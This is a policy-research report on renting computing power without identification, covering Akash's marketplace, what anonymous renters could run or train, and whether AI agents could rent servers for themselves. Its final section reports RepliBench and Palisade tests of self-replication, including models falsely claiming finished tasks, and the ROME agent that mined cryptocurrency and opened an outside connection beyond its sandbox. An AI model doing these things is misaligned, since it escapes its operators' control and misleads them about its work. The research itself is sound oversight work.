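Akash runs a reverse auction, in which owners of spare machines bid for each job. According to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the renter writes a file describing the hardware they need, the programs they want to run and the most they will pay. They then post a request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least 5 ACT, a credit pegged to the US dollar. The request stays open for about five minutes, and bids typically arrive within two.

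Owners can leave bidding to software. Akash's *Provider Service Overview* describes a program that watches the blockchain for new orders, checks whether the owner's machines have room, calculates a price and submits a bid. Every bid requires a refundable deposit, which Akash's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains partly as a security measure. The renter chooses a bid, and the blockchain records a lease between the two accounts. The renter sends the owner the manifest, the detailed instructions for running the programs, only after the lease is recorded. The programs usually start within a minute.

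The protocol holds the deposit in escrow and pays the owner from it with every new block, about every six seconds. A bid of 0.0085 ACT per block comes to 5.10 ACT an hour, so the minimum deposit would last just under an hour. (Akash's example puts the cost of the same bid at a tenth of this, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) When the money runs out, the lease closes and the programs stop. The renter or the owner can also end the lease early, and the renter then gets the unspent deposit back.

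The refund makes a takedown cheaper for the customer than it was at MaxiDed, which gave no refunds. If an Akash owner shuts down an abusive program, the renter loses some time but hardly any rent, and can post the same request again.

### What the ledger and the owner can see

The public ledger, the machine owner and the company behind the website each see a different part of the rental.

| Information | Public ledger | Machine owner | Company running the website |
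|---|---|---|---|
| Renter's account address | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own customers |
| Hardware, price and length of lease | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own customers |
| Which programs the renter runs | Probably only a fingerprint | Yes | Probably, for its own customers |
| Data in the machine's memory | No | Yes, in a standard rental | Not normally |
| Email address or social login | No | No | Yes, for its own customers |

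Akash's documents disagree about whether the manifest, which lists the renter's programs, is public. *Deployments & Lifecycle* says that it goes straight to the owner and stays off the blockchain, while *Architectural Overview* calls it a public, signed document on the blockchain. The first account is more detailed and probably right. It adds that when a renter updates a deployment, the blockchain records a hash of the new file, a short code that can confirm which file the renter used without revealing its contents.

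An ordinary host keeps its rental records private, and investigators may need a court order to see them. On Akash, anyone can look up which account rented from which owner, for how long, and what else the account has rented. But the account is only an address, so investigators still have to trace its payments to identify the renter. They may also need the owner's help to connect an attack to a particular lease, since several renters can use the same owner's machines at once.

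### The protocol and the websites

New users mainly discover the Akash network through its website, Akash Console, according to Akash's proposal *Console* (2025). At the time, a newcomer could start a $10 free trial without signing up or entering a card. The proposal raised the credit to $100 but required both steps and limited each trial deployment to 24 hours. Akash's reasons were commercial, since other cloud companies had stricter trials and free users were tying up machines that new users needed.

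On 18 May 2026 the website also stopped letting people use their own wallets. Beauchamp explains in *Introducing Console Air* that the website's customers sign in with an email address or social media account and pay by card, while the website manages a wallet for them. Customers who wanted to keep control of their wallets had to move to Console Air, open-source software they run themselves.

The blockchain's rules stayed the same. Both versions connect to the same machine owners, and rentals that people had made from their own wallets kept running. Akash's *Choosing Your Console* presents the choice as one of who holds the keys. If police ask the company behind the website about a renter, it may have an email address and a card payment for one of its own customers but nothing on someone who used other software.

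Such a renter may still have given their name to someone else. They can get ACT by burning (destroying) AKT, the network's own token. If they bought the AKT on an exchange, the exchange should have checked their identity. The machine owner could also ask for a name or refuse certain uses, although the automated bidding process doesn't require either.

### Markets with other rules

Dispersed also describes itself as decentralized, but it controls who can use it. Under its terms of May 2026, customers must provide their legal name, email address, nationality and home address. The Cayman Islands foundation that represents the network may ask for identity documents but doesn't promise to, so a customer might get through with unverified details. Customers normally pay by credit card, debit card or gift card.

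The terms also require customers to obey sanctions and export controls. The network can suspend a customer's access, end a job, or give data to the police. The terms contain much less about what customers can expect from machine owners. The foundation promises in one clause to make reasonable efforts to check every owner's identity and background, but according to another, nobody claims to have vetted the owners, and some may be "bad actors".

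A company can also broker other people's machines without a blockchain. Vast.ai lets customers pay by card or through the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Crypto.com, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Vast.ai*. The company tells customers which country a machine is in but not who owns it. The reviewers' first machine was in Czechia, and they could only guess the hosting company from the machine's internet address. Vast.ai handles the accounts and payments itself, so an investigator could start with one company, as with an ordinary reseller.

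Aethir has its own token but makes buyers fill out a form before they can rent, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel's review, *Aethir*. MPost's interview, *Aethir's Mark Rydon On The DePIN Boom*, nevertheless calls its infrastructure permissionless. In it, Rydon, a co-founder, claims nearly 300 data centres in more than 93 countries and says most clients are large AI companies. The reviewers had concluded that the network hadn't yet taken off for AI. It may have grown since then, but Rydon's figures come from the company itself.

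### Where could a government intervene?

To stop a particular rental, a government would most obviously target the machine's owner, who can close the lease. Police who find the machine can also seize it or have the data centre disconnect it. But owners can't easily turn away harmful jobs in advance, because their software bids on the hardware requirements and receives the full manifest only after winning.

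For years, Akash has discussed giving owners more control. Akash's *Content Moderation Working Group* records a first meeting in December 2022, and two months later the Praetor developers (Akash, *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding*) presented plans for a moderation tool. Murty's *Provider Content Moderation* (2024) proposes a shared database of known offensive applications that owners could adapt to their own policies. The proposal is still a draft, with completion estimated for the end of 2026. It is meant to protect owners' reputations. It might block a known program, but it wouldn't identify the person trying to run it.

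Some of these owners may now be private individuals. In February, Akash (2026) announced early access to Homenode, which lets people rent out a home computer with a powerful gaming card. If a renter used one for an attack, the abuse complaint could lead to a household that did not know what its machine was running. Under Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, these owners have a contract with Overclock Labs, the company that created Akash, so a regulator could press Overclock Labs to set conditions for them.

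Investigators trying to identify a renter would do better with the website, the card company or an exchange, which may have a name on file. Websites can also set their own rules. AkashChat, a chatbot site built on the network, bans users from creating malware and can suspend their accounts, according to Akash's *Terms of Service* for the site. Suspending someone there doesn't stop them from renting a machine directly.

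Changing the rules for everyone would require several groups to cooperate. Overclock Labs maintains the code, but the network also relies on token holders' votes and on validators, who run the computers that maintain the blockchain. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* reports that a separate foundation has taken a larger role "to distribute compliance responsibility away from Overclock Labs". Those involved evidently expect regulators to look at the company first. Dividing its duties could mean regulators have to deal with more organisations, though Overclock Labs still coordinates development.

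After a vote with 97 per cent in favour, Akash (2026) announced on 2 November that it would move to Solana, a larger blockchain, over the next 24 months. Token holders who can agree on a change this large could presumably also vote for identity checks, though they might expect to lose customers. After the move, a government that wanted validators to block a wallet would probably have to persuade Solana's validators, who have no particular stake in Akash.

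A government has fewer ways to cut off a renter through the tokens. Software creates ACT when someone burns AKT, so there may be no issuer that a government could ask to freeze one renter's credit. Akash has a "circuit breaker" that pauses the creation of new ACT, but during a pause renters can top up existing deployments with AKT. Exchanges could refuse to sell AKT, but that would also affect lawful customers and wouldn't stop anyone who already had some.

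The market's small size may now be a regulator's biggest advantage. Akash claimed only 64 active providers when Nanos and colleagues tested it, whereas MaxiDed's merchants had used 394 hosting companies. A government could contact 64 owners, at least those in countries that cooperate with it, but this would become much harder if thousands of households joined through Homenode.

### A reported case of anonymous renting

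The best-known raids and sanctions targeted hosts such as Cyberbunker, Virtualine and Aeza, and no case against a decentralized GPU market seems to have become prominent. That is only weak evidence that criminals avoid these markets, because police who trace an attack to a rented machine might treat it like any other server and never mention the market.

The clearest report of anonymous renting involves Chinese AI engineers. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they were using brokers to rent servers with Nvidia chips that American export controls barred from China. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* says that some rented anonymously, using cryptocurrency. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who arranged such deals, had persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to help buy the servers.

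Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* reprints the newspaper's account of the contracts, which were on a blockchain and identified the parties only by strings of letters and numbers. Aw said even he might not know who the buyer was. Chinese companies also often made the deals through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere, which would have obscured the real customer even in an ordinary contract.

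Lawyers familiar with US sanctions told the newspaper that the buyers, sellers and middlemen had broken no law, according to Coinlive's *Heavy news breaks out from China and the United States*. A similar deal large enough to fall under the American rule of November 2026 could now run into trouble, because a seller who doesn't know the buyer can't give chip suppliers the ownership records they should collect.

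### What can go wrong for the renter

Akash's proposal *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)* (2020) acknowledges that a machine's owner can spy on the renter, because the owner has physical access to the machine and can read sensitive data in its memory. An unknown owner also has less of a reputation to lose than Amazon does. The proposal says Amazon's employees could inspect a customer's application too, but customers trust Amazon to prevent this because of its brand.

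The owner may also misdescribe the hardware. Akash relies on independent auditors who check machines and publish signed statements on the blockchain, and renters can choose to accept bids only from audited owners. *Architectural Overview* claims that this removes the need to trust owners' descriptions, but Akash's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* says that manual checks are becoming hard to manage as the network grows. Anyone on the network can act as an auditor, so the reliability of an audit depends on the auditor's reputation.

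A machine can become unavailable in the middle of a job because it breaks down or because its owner closes the lease, which Akash says is rare, and unfinished work may be lost. In November 2026 Akash announced a market for booking graphics processors months ahead. It will check each lease hourly and automatically search for a replacement if an owner stops serving. Only "certified participants" will be able to join the pilot in early 2027.

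The SemiAnalysis reviews offer some independent evidence of how well these markets work. They are part of a wider comparison of GPU clouds, which TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis ClusterMAX 2.0* covered in November 2025. On Akash, Nanos and colleagues asked for an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre chip, but couldn't get one or its predecessor, the H100. They then tried older and consumer models, but gave up after a few hours without a bid for an RTX 4090, a gaming card. They called Akash "basically not ready for any workloads".

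The market failed to provide even a common gaming card, though this was one attempt by one team and supply may have improved since. The reviewers had no more success with Clore, a token-based market for hobbyists' machines. In *Clore*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report problems signing up for an account and a lack of basic security and reliability features. They did get a working machine from Vast.ai, but found its reliability unpredictable and thought it best suited to hobbyists and individual developers.

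SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* rates Vast.ai "Bronze", the lowest category it recommends, and puts Akash, Aethir and Clore below that as "Underperforming". The "Underperforming" group also includes conventional companies, so decentralization can't be the only reason for a poor rating. The reviewers look for features that matter mainly to AI developers using many machines together. Someone who needs a single GPU for an afternoon might need much less.

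### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing is meant to let a renter use a machine without trusting its owner. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes hardware that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, so an owner who controls the operating system finds only encrypted data. Akash added confidential computing as an option in 2026, and Akash's *Confidential Compute* still labels it experimental.

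Osuri, who founded Akash, says in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that confidential compute hides data even from people with physical access to the machine. This is a vendor's claim, and such protection is difficult because a machine's owner can spend as long as they like looking for a weakness in the hardware.

The renter also needs evidence that the protection is switched on, since a dishonest owner could lie about it. In a process called attestation, the renter sends the machine a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of the hardware and software. The renter checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the expected values. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. Osuri notes that without attestation the renter has isolation but no proof of it,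 and that Akash's launch demonstration left this step out.

Attestation can also show that a chip is the model the owner advertised, which would reduce the need for manual audits. But it requires suitable hardware, and in 2025 Akash's list of supported graphics processors included only the H100 and H200, which the reviewers couldn't get, and none of the gaming cards that Homenode began with. Osuri warns that capacity is at an early stage and that renters may get no bids. Encrypting memory slows ordinary work by about 1 to 5 per cent, and loading a large model also takes longer on the H100's generation of chips.

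The owner can still switch the machine off, and the account address and lease are still public. But the owner can no longer look inside the machine for signs of crime and has to rely more on outside complaints. For now, the owner can still examine the program, because Akash's confidential rentals accept only software packages that anyone can download. That may reveal little if the program is a general tool. Akash's example runs a program that downloads a language model after it starts, so an owner could work out that the renter was running a chatbot but not what they were asking it.

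## How much computing can be rented without a name, and what could it run?

Someone who managed to rent one machine with eight data-centre GPUs without giving a name could run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters for about $22,000 a month at late-2026 prices. Training a frontier model would take a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips about 40 years. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing people can rent worldwide without identifying themselves, so the evidence on supply comes from a few markets that publish counts. One of them, Akash, had only 249 GPUs of all kinds in June 2026.

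### What different uses need

A phishing page or a botnet's control server needs little computing power and no GPU, so one cheap virtual server is enough. At MaxiDed, the median price of a virtual server that allowed abuse was $35 a month.

The main constraint on running a language model is memory. The GPUs use the model's parameters for every word they produce, so the parameters have to fit in GPU memory for the model to run at a useful speed. Some open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, have about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 GB at one byte each. Eight Nvidia H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, or 141 GB each. That leaves about 128 GB for the text the model is working on, which limits how many long documents or users it can handle at once.

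Narahari (2026), in a buyer's guide on Akash's website, found H200 GPUs at $3.85 to $10.60 an hour each, with most of the rates collected on 20 August. Renting eight for a 30-day month would cost $22,176 at the lowest rate and about $61,000 at the highest. Few customers would need them all month, though, and a weekend at the lowest rate would cost less than $1,500.

Smaller models are much cheaper to run. The other GPU prices in the table are average bids that Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* listed on 25 November 2026.

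| Model | Memory for parameters | Hardware that holds it | Cost of a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | One RTX 4090 gaming card (24 GB) | $259 |
| 70 billion at 8 bits | 70 GB | One H100 (80 GB) | $1,966 |
| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 500 GB | Eight H100s (640 GB) | $15,725 |
| 1 trillion at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | $22,176 |

Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they need, usually with some loss of accuracy. The gaming card costs less than twice as much as MaxiDed's median dedicated server for abusive customers, at $146. A 30-billion-parameter model is weaker than the largest ones, but it may be good enough to write scam messages. A ransomware group as successful as Black Basta could afford even the most expensive option in the table.

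### How many GPUs could a renter actually get?

A machine with a listed price may already be in use. Akash's live data showed 61 providers with 249 GPUs on 23 June 2026, according to *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an investment blog's analysis. Of those GPUs, 119 were in use, leaving 130 available. An earlier reading of Akash Network's public counter showed 645 GPUs and 73 providers. The company also claimed "1,000+ GPUs deployed" in 2025, but that figure may include machines that had since left the network.

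Revenue provides a rough check on these counts. TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari, reports that renters on Akash spent $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, or about $117 an hour. At November's average price of $2.73 an hour, that would have rented about 43 H100s at a time. Prices were lower early in the year, so the money could have paid for somewhat more, but some of it went on machines without GPUs. By the blog's figures, daily revenue roughly doubled between February and May, but the market was still small.

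Many of the free GPUs would also be unsuitable. Akash's network includes H100s and H200s, but also gaming cards with 24 GB of memory or less, and some older cards on its price list have only 2 GB. The June count doesn't break down the free GPUs by model. In November the price list had no price for the H200, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 were offered only on request.

To run the trillion-parameter model well, the renter needs eight large GPUs in one machine, where they can exchange data quickly. Eight H200s in eight different places have enough memory, but the connections between them are slow. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if it is split across eight machines, each token requires a pass through all of them. If each transfer took 50 milliseconds, the network would add about 0.4 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take more than three minutes.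 That would be tedious in a conversation but would matter less to someone producing thousands of messages in parallel.

Akash offers clusters with fast connections between machines, but customers have to request a quote through a bulk order form. Aethir's buyers also fill out a form. A customer who needs more than one machine's worth of well-connected GPUs will probably have to deal with a salesperson, who may want to know who is buying. Software can handle the whole process for smaller rentals, but Nanos and colleagues couldn't get even one H200 when they tried.

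Some networks of home computers are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad, a company in Utah, lists more than 60,000 gaming GPUs active each day, with prices starting at $0.02 an hour. These GPUs could run many copies of a small model. But Salad sells the computing directly and can decide what information to ask customers for, so its size is little evidence of how much computing can be rented anonymously. Far Labs, a startup in Abu Dhabi, plans to split models across several home machines and promises delays of 100 milliseconds or less, but it has not yet proved this at scale.

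A large GPU count also doesn't guarantee useful computing. Pearl is a blockchain promoted as a way to turn cryptocurrency mining into AI work. According to a preprint described by Tom's Hardware, it used the equivalent of 320,000 gaming cards to multiply random numbers and produced no useful AI computation.

GPUs were scarce across the industry in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites figures showing that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as capacity sold out. The median price without a contract was still rising in September. Akash, which published the article, benefits if readers think GPUs are scarce elsewhere, but the figures come from outside trackers. A shortage probably hurts anonymous customers most,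 because a seller with a waiting list can choose a known company that will sign for a year.

None of these counts measures how many GPUs someone could rent without identification. Akash rents the same machines to customers who sign in and pay by card and to those who use only a wallet. Ordinary GPU clouds may also have resellers who ask for less identification than the clouds do. To measure the anonymous share, researchers would have to try renting from a large sample of sellers and record what each one asked for and whether it provided a machine. Akash's whole network had 249 GPUs in June, which is the most anyone could have rented there anonymously. That is a third of the roughly 750 H100s at which the American chip rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

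### Training a frontier model

Enough computing power to train a frontier model is much harder to obtain than enough memory to run one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) implies that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took between 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The calculation below uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

The H100 and H200 have the same processor. Narahari gives its top speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for 8-bit numbers and includes a shortcut that skips zeros. Ordinary 16-bit training without the shortcut has a peak of about a quarter of that, or 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable assumption for their actual speed.

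1,000 GPUs × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> ≈ 1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 40 years

8-bit arithmetic could at best halve the time. The developer would need about 146,000 H100s to finish in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic. That is nearly half the computing power of the largest data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The run would use 350 million GPU-hours and cost about $960 million at Akash's November price. Sellers would probably investigate a customer that large. Akash's 249 GPUs would have needed about 160 years, even if all of them had been H100s and available.

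### Why training needs fast connections

Scattered machines can also train a model together over the internet, which could in principle avoid the need for one large cluster. The difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, each chip processes some text and calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the chips then combine their changes before continuing. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second.

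Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large AI model. Epoch AI gives the example of training DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, over connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each update would move 32 bits per parameter twice, or about 43 trillion bits, which would take around eight days. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training would take about 5,000 years.

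One of the two main ways developers reduce the traffic is to let each machine work alone for many steps before it shares its changes. The DiLoCo method allows up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, although the loss grows as more machines join. Going from one group of machines to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to match its result.

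The other way is to compress the changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 most important ones from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant kept what it hadn't sent and added most of it to later rounds. Participants also shared changes only once every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in traffic to a factor of about 4,400. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

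This approach still requires each participant to hold the entire model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead split the model into seven slices. Each machine held one slice and passed its results, compressed about a hundredfold, to a machine with the next. Gaming cards could therefore join a run for a model too large for any one of them. Over 40 days, there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures among contributors. For the same computing power, the system achieved 63 per cent as much training as a cluster of H100s would have.

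### How large have these runs become?

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. The table uses this rule to estimate the size of four runs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Open to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | No, approved participants |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No, approved participants |
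| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, using Agora) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Yes, through a gatekeeper program |

The largest of these, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the computing in the frontier example. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Finishing a large run over the internet doesn't guarantee a useful model, however. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on four-choice questions.

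Prime Intellect has also used scattered machines for a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its best attempts. Most of the machines only run the model and send back its answers, so slow connections matter less. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The company did its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

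Epoch AI found that training runs carried out over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up about five and a half years after December 2025. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely by 2030 because the organisers would struggle to gather enough machines. The largest network it found was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

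In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans for a much larger successor to Covenant-72B. Nobody seems to have announced a finished model since.

Large companies are also interested in training across several sites, but for different reasons. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that the developer would not have to find 10 gigawatts of power in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats such projects separately from volunteer runs over the internet. It is much easier to identify who is behind a company's project, since one known company controls the sites.

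### Could an anonymous developer use these methods?

Training over the internet makes it somewhat easier to train a model anonymously, because a renter no longer needs all the GPUs in one place. But joining an open run may still take more than an ordinary computer. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which Akash offers only on request. Participants also exchanged their changes to the model through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company that could close an account or receive a court order for its records.

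Training Pluralis-8B required only modest machines, but a program run by Pluralis decided which ones could join, and the company's servers saved copies of the model during training. Someone else could leave that program out, since Pluralis has published the code and says the training programs work without it. They would have to find hundreds of contributors and keep out saboteurs without the company's help.

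An anonymous developer could rent all the machines instead of recruiting volunteers. At the same 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run the size of Covenant-72B would take about 330,000 H100-hours and cost around $900,000 at Akash's November price. The trained model would be roughly as good as one that Meta released for free in 2023. Most criminals would do better to download a newer open-weight model and pay only to run it.

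Adapting a downloaded model is also much cheaper than training one. To turn its model into a chatbot, Covenant AI trained it on another 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the original amount. By the same arithmetic, this would take about 4,500 H100-hours and cost around $12,000. Akash advertises its gaming cards for an even cheaper method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Someone could use such methods to make a model better at fraud, or less likely to refuse harmful requests, with far less computing than any of the identity rules for large AI customers would cover.

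Training over the internet could eventually be a problem for those rules too. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a training network of that size could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, similar to what GPT-4 needed. This total is about the threshold Egan and Heim proposed for identifying customers, but their scheme relies on cloud providers to notice when a customer reaches it, and no provider would see the total if thousands of volunteers used their own machines.

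## Could an AI agent rent servers for itself?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser. An agent can already rent a server if somebody gives it money and the host doesn't ask for identification, and in 2026 one reportedly did. Keeping the server without human help is much harder, and no public case seems to show an agent earning enough to cover its costs. In tests by a British government institute, AI models were good at buying computing power but failed a simulated identity check, and they struggled to keep copies of themselves running.

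An agent would have to get through several steps, and different people or companies could stop it at each one.

| Step | What the agent needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding money | A wallet and a first deposit | Whoever runs the agent's computer |
| Opening an account | Contact details the host accepts | The host |
| Passing an identity check | A person or company with documents | The host, a bank or an exchange |
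| Setting up the machine | Technical skill and a model to run | The host, or the company that supplies the model |
| Paying the next bill | A regular income | Customers, exchanges and payment companies |
| Surviving complaints | A host that ignores them, or somewhere else to go | The host, its upstream provider or the police |

Some markets don't require customers to give a name. Under Akash's published procedure, for example, software could in principle complete the whole order if a suitable machine were available.

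### Why software can hold money

An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so it can't pass a bank's checks and open an account in its own name. An unhosted wallet involves no such checks. Its private key is a very large random number, so any program can generate one and calculate the wallet's address from it. To spend money, the program signs a payment with the key. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough money, but the signature doesn't show whether a person or a program made it.

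A new wallet is empty, though, so somebody has to send it money. Whoever runs the agent's computer can usually copy the key or switch the agent off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two fields, therefore distinguishes automation from autonomy. A wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but it doesn't make the agent harder to shut down.

Companies now promote wallets for AI agents. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, quotes a headline about a tool that the exchange Coinbase released in February 2026 to "give any agent a wallet". She responds with a mock instruction telling such agents to send her everything they have. A stranger might get an agent to send its money this way, because language models can mistake text they read for instructions.

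Coinbase also developed x402, a payment protocol named after the web status code for "Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains how it works. An agent asks a website for data or an answer from another AI model, for example, and the website replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in USDC, a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze the coins at a particular address, so it could block even these payments.

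Google, Visa, and Stripe with its partner Tempo Labs have competing protocols, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), but x402 has by far the most traffic. The hundreds of millions of x402 payments that promoters cite as proof that an economy of AI agents has arrived are poor evidence of how much agents buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that anyone can inflate the count almost for free, because the facilitator covers the network fees. The ledger also doesn't show who controls a payment. x402 payments look the same as other authorised USDC transfers, so counting those transfers gives only an upper limit on the number of x402 payments. Nobody could use these records to work out how many agents are renting servers.

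### What the tests found

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself across the internet. *RepliBench* divides this into four abilities: obtaining the model's own parameters, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. It has 20 evaluations containing 65 tasks (though one caption gives 86). In one task, a model had to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message verification, and in another it had to fool a simple KYC check. The models worked in an isolated environment, mostly with imitations of real companies' services.

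The institute tested seven leading models. They were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. Some could persuade simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the KYC check completely, and they had trouble setting up a copy that would keep running.

The best model scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 evaluations, and in nine when the institute used only the hardest versions. These scores overstate how reliable the models are, because the institute gave each model ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. One success may be enough to rent a server if the host allows repeated attempts, but an agent that pays its bills correctly only 7 per cent of the time will soon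 lose it.

Some models reported finishing tasks they had not started. Others identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. Their scores may therefore understate what they could do. But the simulated services were simpler than real ones, which would make the scores overstate how well the models would perform in the real world.

The institute designed RepliBench mainly to find out what models can't do. A model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to put them together. Rising scores therefore give less reason for reassurance, but they don't prove that an agent could survive on its own.

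The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 per cent for two models from the summer of 2025. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in replicating themselves in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of them trying to do so without a prompt.

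An average success rate of 60 per cent can include a step that nearly always fails. Even if an agent had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of the six steps in the table above, it would complete all six in one attempt less than 5 per cent of the time (0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.047). This is only an illustration, because the chances at different steps are probably related and an agent can often try again.

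The results are also more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. The failed KYC check is especially weak evidence about current models, because the institute expected better image generation to raise the scores substantially. An agent that passed a document check might still be stopped if the host also required payment from a matching bank account. In a 2026 Palisade Research test, agents copied models onto machines they had broken into rather than rented, and the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

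### An agent that took computing instead of renting it

Some agents have misused computing resources when no one was testing them for it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes a case that arose while the team was training ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar tasks. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. ROME was supposed to work inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

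Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like attempts to reach internal systems and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the actions itself.

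The agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors assigned to training, and had opened a remote connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It had not been told to do either, and its tasks did not require it. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. They don't say how much the agent mined or whose wallet would have received the money, so the incident is weak evidence that it was trying to accumulate its own money. The team later trained the agent on examples of safe behaviour and tightened its restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The team and Alibaba did not immediately answer Axios' questions.

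ROME did not need to rent servers because the team had already opened the account, installed the machines and was paying the bill. An agent like this can skip the deposit, the identity check and the search for a host, so rules about new customers would not affect it. But it depends entirely on the account's owner, who can see unusual traffic and cut the agent off. Mining uses computing power to make money, whereas an agent that rents a server has to find the money first.

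### Agents that paid for their own hosting

People are giving agents more tools for moving money. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for agents. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new ones let an agent carry out transactions instead of only reading information. The institute counted listings, so its figures don't measure how many people used the tools.

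The clearest reported case of an AI agent paying for its own server comes from Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallet software. In 2026, Alby publicised what it called the first AI agent to create a "child" bot and pay for its own infrastructure. The agent's purchases included a virtual server, and it paid over the Lightning network, which handles small, fast bitcoin payments.

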